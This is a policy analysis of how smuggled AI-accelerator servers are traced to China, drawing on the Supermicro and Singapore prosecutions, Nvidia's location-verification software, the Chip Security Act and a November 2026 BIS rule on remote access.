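American prosecutors say they have got further with another large buyer, in a separate case from the order for 232 servers that a server maker cancelled. In a March 2026 indictment, they allege that a Southeast Asian company, which they call "Company-1", bought at least $2.5 billion of Supermicro's servers, and that brokers helped to pass servers on to customers in China.

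At the $266,000 per server in that cancelled order, $2.5 billion would buy about 9,400 servers with some 75,000 accelerators, though the real number depends on the models. The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers Company-1 allegedly bought, and some of them may not have reached China.

In this trace, Company-1 was the last custodian in the ordinary sales records. If CAR had found one of the servers and sent Supermicro a trace request, Supermicro could have truthfully replied with Company-1's name and a date. Company-1 was a genuine buyer that had paid for the servers. An honest reply from Company-1 would have led to the brokers, but according to the indictment it had strong reasons not to give one.

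Criminal investigators could look at more than invoices. Prosecutors rely partly on messages between people involved in the alleged scheme, which nobody would hand over in response to a written request. Those messages allowed prosecutors to describe the role of brokers, whose names might not appear in the server maker's files.

The indictment also alleges that the scheme deceived inspectors who were checking that the servers were still at their documented location. If so, the inspections produced records that made Company-1 look like the final user, and anyone who relied on those records would have had no reason to look for the next holder.

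The accused include people connected with the server maker. In its component traces, CAR generally assumes that the manufacturer is honest but has lost track of its product. That is reasonable for a relay maker with thousands of customers, but an employee of an accelerator seller could earn a great deal from a single large customer. An investigator may need to check the seller's reply against bank or carrier records.

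An indictment is the prosecution's version of events, which the defendants can contest at trial. Supermicro was not among the defendants. Even if the prosecutors win, the public may not learn where each server went, because they can prove a conspiracy without tracing all 9,400 servers.

### The Singapore charges

Singapore's prosecutors have brought charges over 917 servers. At eight accelerators each, the servers would hold about 7,300 accelerators, roughly a tenth of the estimate for Company-1. Prosecutors allege that the buyers lied to their suppliers about who would use the servers. Singapore brought the same kind of cheating charge in the case of the sonar system for Myanmar.

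When the first charges came, in early 2025, K. Shanmugam, then Singapore's home affairs minister, said that Dell and Supermicro had supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, which had sent them on to Malaysia. He said the authorities did not know for certain whether Malaysia was the final destination.

The suppliers' records would have ended with the Singapore companies and whichever end user those companies had named. Singapore's investigators revealed the next step because they could use police powers on companies in their own territory, which neither CAR nor Bloomberg can do. Those powers did not extend to Malaysia, so learning what happened there required help from the Malaysian authorities or from somebody who had handled the goods.

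Because the offence is lying to the supplier, prosecutors have little need to trace the servers to their final user. If a company promised to keep 100 servers and sold them the next week, it may have cheated the supplier whether the servers went to Shanghai or stayed in Johor. A conviction would show that the supplier's papers named a false end user, but it might not reveal the real one.

This also makes the 917 servers different from the loan documents. Singapore's investigators could examine the sales at the source and then had to look for the machines, while Bloomberg started from a machine in Shanghai and had to look for its sale. A list of the serial numbers in the Singapore case would let anyone who later found one of those servers match it to its sale immediately.

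### Chinese resellers in 2024

An earlier example comes from April 2024, when Reuters reported that Chinese organisations had bought restricted Nvidia chips from small local resellers after Washington tightened its export controls in November 2023. The chips were inside servers made by Gigabyte, Dell and Supermicro. Reuters found the purchases in tender documents, which Chinese public bodies publish when they buy equipment.

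A tender names the buyer and the winning reseller, so Reuters could identify both, but not the company that had supplied the reseller. The manufacturers' ordinary records would lead to some earlier distributor or integrator. Without serial numbers, nobody could say which of the manufacturers' many sales matched a server in a tender.

The date of that missing sale mattered, but Reuters could not establish whether the resellers had acquired the servers before the rules changed, according to AsiaOne. If a reseller bought a server in September 2023 and sold it to a university the following January, the export to the reseller might have been lawful, even though the same export in December would have needed a licence. Gigabyte said at the time that it complied with Taiwanese laws and international regulations, and the tenders could not disprove this.

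The rack in Shanghai can't be stock exported before the controls, because the United States has never allowed Blackwell chips into China without a licence and Gigabyte says it sold the rack in late 2025. If the rack is in Shanghai and nobody had a licence to send it there, somebody broke American export rules after it left Gigabyte. The Malaysian customer's records are the obvious place to look for who did.

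## Would AI accelerators escape the dead end?

A trace that starts from an accelerator's serial number should reach the first buyer almost every time, if the server maker is willing to check its records. Gigabyte matched the rack in Shanghai with a customer within about three days, while a chip maker may take half a year to name a distributor. But some causes of the dead end would remain.

| Why a trace stops | Ordinary part | AI accelerator |
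|---|---|---|
| The unit has no mark of its own | Usual | Rare, unless somebody fakes the label |
| The part is too cheap to justify paperwork | Usual | No longer a reason |
| Sellers mix their stock | A minority of sellers | Harmless if they record serial numbers |
| No licence file exists | Usual | Usual for Malaysia and Singapore until 19 November 2026 |
| The maker can't see resales | Usual | Still true beyond the server maker's own customer |
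| A seller keeps its customer secret | Probably common | Still true, with more money at stake |
| A buyer names a false end user | Sometimes | Prosecutors allege it in several large cases |
| The records are in another country | Usual | Still true |

The age of the records is also less of a problem. Most of the disputed servers were sold after 2022, so the sellers should still have the paperwork, even under Singapore's five-year retention rule.

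### The causes that remain

Nvidia can't always trace its chips after a customer resells them. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He also had "great confidence" that Nvidia's customers don't send chips to China (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*). Both statements can be true if the smugglers buy from Nvidia's customers. Huang added that he believed Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to anyone it thought would divert them (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*), and a relay maker could honestly say the same about its relays.

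High prices fund better records, but they also give smugglers more money to spend on deception. Suppose a $266,000 server sells for 30% more in China. The smuggler makes about $80,000 per server before costs, which is enough to rent an office, hire a director and set up a website. FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026) reports that the defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly staged "dummy" servers in warehouses ahead of inspections and used false serial numbers. FDD is a Washington think tank that favours tougher controls. As of March 2026, two of the three defendants were in custody awaiting trial and the third was a fugitive.

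The first buyer may also be a front. FDD points out that Chinese firms operating in the United States can freely buy chips that need a licence for export to China. In November 2025, American prosecutors accused four people of using a front company in Florida to buy Nvidia chips and export them illegally, after Chinese firms had wired it $4 million. Anyone tracing those chips would quickly reach Florida and find a lawful domestic sale.

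Jurisdiction is much the same for accelerators as for relays. The United States claims that its export rules apply to an accelerator wherever it goes, but its officials still can't search an office in Kuala Lumpur or Shanghai without help from the local government.

### Rented accelerators

Component traces assume that whoever uses a part has it, which isn't true of a rented accelerator.

Many Chinese companies have got around the export rules by renting accelerators abroad, TechSpot reports. Aolani, a cloud company in Singapore, planned to lease advanced computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. A trace of one of Aolani's servers could find every serial number at the location on the invoice and still not identify the user.

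The cloud company's billing records are probably easier to find than a broker's customer list. But unless someone tells investigators about the rental, they have no hardware to start tracing from, and searching data centres in Shanghai would not turn up the rented chips.

### The same break, one sale later?

There is a good case that accelerator traces would still reach a dead end, just in a different place. Published accounts trace the rack in Shanghai only as far as Gigabyte's Malaysian customer, and the servers in the Singapore case only as far as Malaysia. A serial number helps until the item reaches someone with a reason to keep quiet, and smugglers need only one such person to break the trace.

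With the made-up response rates of 40%, 20% and 10% for three successive links, a trace has a 0.8% chance of getting through all three. If serial numbers raise the first rate to 95% and the others stay the same, the chance becomes 1.9%. That more than doubles the number of successful traces, but about 98 out of 100 still fail.

However, the later rates might not stay the same. A relay trace can get lost among a thousand possible buyers, but one known company either still has the rack or knows who took it. That information almost certainly exists, so police with a warrant have something to look for. A relay in a missile is usually destroyed within seconds of its first real use, while the servers remain useful for years after they arrive, so there is time to find them.

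Accelerators look like a different problem for police and prosecutors, who have few suspects and good evidence to collect, if the right government wants to collect it. A reporter or a private group such as CAR can't compel anyone to answer, so their traces end in much the same way, one sale later.

Officials don't necessarily use their power to ask. When Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Huang whether anyone in the federal government had questioned him about chip smuggling, he answered "Not that I recall", CBS News reports. Officials may still have dealt with his staff.

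### What would a UN panel have learned?

No UN panel investigates AI chips, because the export controls are American and China could veto a Security Council resolution to create one. If a panel existed with the same powers as the one on North Korea, it could ask anyone for information but could not compel them to answer.

In the Shanghai case, the panel could have got as far as Gigabyte, as Bloomberg did, but Gigabyte could have refused to name its customer. The panel would then have written to Malaysia and China. If China had answered as it did about the Swiss motors, the panel would have had two accounts it could not reconcile and no way to visit the data centre.

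In the Supermicro case the panel might have done worse. It would probably have relied on the allegedly staged inspections, recorded the Southeast Asian buyer as the end user and ended its investigation.

It would have done best in Singapore, but only because the authorities there had already followed the servers as far as Malaysia.

All of this assumes that the panel has obtained a serial number. After a missile strike, the country that was hit has the wreckage and wants the trace to succeed. A smuggled server's serial number is harder to get, because the server is in a locked building and its owner paid a lot for it and wants to keep it. The host government may also want it there.

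So finding the item, the first step of an accelerator trace, may be the hardest. The serial number in Shanghai came to light because a company wanted a loan, and the people most likely to share others are those who handle the machines for their own reasons, such as lenders, insurers, repair technicians, buyers of used equipment and former employees.

### A register of resales

A register of owners, like the ones many countries keep for cars, could extend records past the first buyer. Each seller would file the accelerator's serial number, the buyer's name, the date and the new location.

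A smuggler could fail to file, or file a false name. The register would still help, because the last registered owner would remain answerable for the machine. Gigabyte's Malaysian customer would have to produce the rack or the record of its sale, not just say it had sold the rack. But a shell company could take ownership and then dissolve, so the register would need some check on new owners.

Sellers would object that the register reveals who their customers are. That is a serious worry for a small integrator if its suppliers can search the entries, but much less so if only officials can. Governments would also have to agree on who runs the register. If the US government ran it and recorded sales between Malaysian companies, it would have a detailed view of Malaysia's computing industry, and Malaysia might reasonably want the same information about American data centres.

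The November 2026 American rule on advanced chips comes close to a register in one respect. It requires a licence for shipments "to or within" five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A reseller in Kuala Lumpur that sells a server to an integrator in the same city should now apply for a licence, which would leave a file naming both companies. The file would exist only if the reseller obeyed a foreign rule about a domestic sale.

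### Reporting duties for resellers

Under existing American rules, anyone who receives the goods along the way has a responsibility to prevent their diversion, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025). The law firm advises data-centre operators to find out who owns and uses the accelerators in their buildings. But a duty to prevent diversion is different from a duty to report who bought the server, so a careful reseller could still be deceived by a buyer and never give the buyer's name to anyone.

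Commerce Department guidance pushes sellers to ask more questions. In May 2025 BIS published warning signs specific to accelerators, including a data centre that can't show it has the power and cooling to run the hardware. This is a good test because a trader with a small warehouse would fail it. According to older advice to exporters, quoted in a June 2026 letter from the Senate Banking Committee, officials may conclude that a seller knew about a violation if it went ahead despite unexplained warning signs. Deliberately looking away can also count against the seller.

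Licences can go further. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each for G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia, on condition that both meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). An official tracing one of G42's accelerators should therefore have far better records than CAR would find for a relay sold in Dubai. CAR would benefit from those records only if the department shared them, and the department hasn't published the requirements in detail.

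Under the November rule, buyers with American headquarters don't need a licence in the five countries, but whoever exports or transfers the goods has to report the transaction. FDD wants Congress to pass stronger due-diligence laws, arguing that the smuggling cases show self-policing has failed. Huang told the Senate that no company could stop smuggling alone and offered to share information with the government, but he didn't propose legally requiring resellers to do the same.

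### Checks on site

An inspector can check a random sample of the accelerators in a data centre instead of counting every one. Suppose the records list 10,000 and the operator has secretly sold 1,000. If the inspector picks 30 serial numbers at random and asks to see those machines, the chance that all 30 are there is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4%, so a short visit would catch the operator about 96% of the time. If only 100 accelerators were missing, checking 30 would catch the operator about 26% of the time, and the inspector would need to check about 300 to reach 95%.

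Checking serial numbers against a list only works if the numbers are real. The inspector should read them from the running processors, because a dummy server with a printed label would pass a visual check. The list also has to come from the sellers, because an operator could leave off the machines it has sold.

Audits are also harder to prepare for when the operator has no warning. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, criticises a bill in Congress for allowing "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random. Rehman argues that operators with notice can move incriminating objects before the auditors arrive. Operators who have diverted accelerators would more often use the notice to bring in stand-ins for the missing machines. But foreign inspectors usually need the host government's consent, which can take away the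 surprise.

Nvidia says it will keep checking customers' sites after shipment. It can make access a condition of future supply, so it may be able to get in faster than an American official. But a supplier that finds a large customer cheating loses sales, so officials have good reason to repeat some of the checks.

### Confirming where a chip is

An accelerator can also transmit data about itself, which no relay can do. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool uses data that identify the processor, along with the delay when it communicates with Nvidia's servers, to estimate the country where the chip is running, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*.

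The delay limits how far away the accelerator can be, because nothing travels faster than light and signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a question and gets the answer within 10 milliseconds, the accelerator can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so the round trip would take at least 38 milliseconds. A smuggler can make an accelerator seem further away by slowing its replies, but can't make it seem closer.

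Estimating a chip's location from network timing is too coarse for some borders. Real networks add delays, and Hong Kong and Shenzhen are so close that timing alone would hardly separate them. It should be enough to tell Malaysia from Shanghai. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* describes how the software checks the processor's identity and firmware with cryptographic certificates to stop another machine from answering in the chip's place.

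The simplest way for a smuggler to avoid Nvidia's location-tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, is not to run it. The software was optional when Nvidia introduced it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the software for AI clouds outside the United States. Customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 accelerators, or about 2% of a year's sales if Nvidia sells roughly five million a year.

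Once the tool is compulsory, an accelerator's failure to report becomes evidence that it may be missing. If a cloud company bought 10,000 accelerators and only 9,200 report, Nvidia has a list of 800 serial numbers to ask about. Some will be in repair or in boxes, so the company would need time to explain. The comparison of Megaspeed's imports with Nvidia's records lacked this kind of list. But the requirement might not apply to the next buyer of a rack like Gigabyte's, because a trader that resells servers isn't a cloud company.

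Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip is in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

#### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would turn such measures into law. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered products sent abroad, so that officials can verify whether they have been diverted.

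Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company statements, and a signal that an accelerator sends when it comes online among the options for verifying location. Rehman reads the text as letting the department choose any one of them. A signal built into the chip would be much harder to fake than a company statement, since a company that lied about its end user can also lie about a location. The bill also asks for verification only "to the maximum extent practicable", which leaves room for a weak version.

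The Chip Security Act is not yet law. In November it was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering adding to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to add three export-control bills to the defence bill. The Act is probably one of them. The others include the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

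The chip industry has mostly opposed the tracking requirement. The Semiconductor Industry Association called it "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America reports that he has nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to questions about it. Estimating which country a chip is in is clearly possible, since Nvidia sells software that does it. The association may still be right that nobody has tested a compulsory system across several manufacturers.

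*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September the two companies were lobbying the Trump administration to remove or soften the chip provisions in the defence bill. Nvidia has since moved closer to Congress. In November it announced its support for a law on remote access and said lawmakers should set limits on sales to "countries of concern". *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Bloomberg described this as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls. The announcement came the day before Huang faced questions in Congress, so the timing was probably deliberate.

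One objection from customers is that Fleet Intelligence also collects figures on usage, power and faults, which could show a competitor how busy a data centre is. Nvidia has published the source code of the part that runs on customers' machines, so operators can check what it sends, and says the service has no "kill switch" to disable a chip remotely, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Software Service Tracks GPU Location*. A mandatory signal inside the chip would be harder to inspect, and foreign governments may not want hospitals or ministries to depend on hardware that reports to an American company.

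In July, Beijing denounced the plan to put three chip measures in the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China's objection is unsurprising because it is the target of the controls, but buyers in other countries could also turn to chips without a tracking function.

### Closing the route

The United States and Nvidia have meanwhile chosen a blunter measure than tracing. A Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) observed that US policymakers were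 already looking beyond the point of shipment at the start of the year.

The rule requires a licence for chips that the seller knows will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the American measure of a chip's computing power. An H200 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 of them, or 95 servers. A Chinese customer could rent 700 H200s without crossing it. If the customer rented 700 in each of several data centres, the chips would be counted together if the sites are networked to work as a unit, but perhaps not otherwise.

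Data centres that already provide more than this to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". They also have to identify their end users, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). A trace of a rented server lacks this record. It will be useful if data centres can tell a Chinese company's subsidiary from an ordinary customer. To do that, they need ownership registers that few of them can search.

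The rule may also need a firmer legal basis. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, has argued that physical export controls don't apply to remote access, and the House has passed his bill to extend the controls to cover it. The law firm Morrison Foerster says some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals are contestable.

The country-wide licence requirement covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the rule describes as presenting a higher than normal risk of diversion. Nvidia then reportedly went further and told manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro passed this on to their buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), citing the Financial Times. It was unclear whether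 the halt was temporary, and Nvidia declined to comment.

Stopping shipments is attractive because nobody has to find out where the servers went. Nvidia can do it with a few messages to its partners, while no relay maker could keep its products out of Singapore. Stopping shipments also works before the sale, when a supplier still has some control over the goods.

Much of the harm falls on legitimate buyers. TechSpot reports that some bankers stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for Aolani's project, and a cloud executive complained that nobody knew how to apply for the licence while the 90-day period was running. Nobody has published the share of servers in these countries that were diverted, so it isn't known how many legitimate orders the halt blocks for each order that would have been diverted.

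Smugglers can also move to other countries, as some of the chip trade did after the sanctions on Russia, and a halt in four countries gives buyers a reason to try another. If Nvidia resumes shipments under licence, however, the rule could make later traces easier, because BIS would have a named buyer and user on file for most servers sent to the region.

Neither measure recovers the servers already there. The rule does cover their resale and re-export, even by someone not involved in the original purchase. But a seller who intends to break it won't apply for a licence, and American officials would still need the Malaysian or Singaporean authorities to look at that seller's books.
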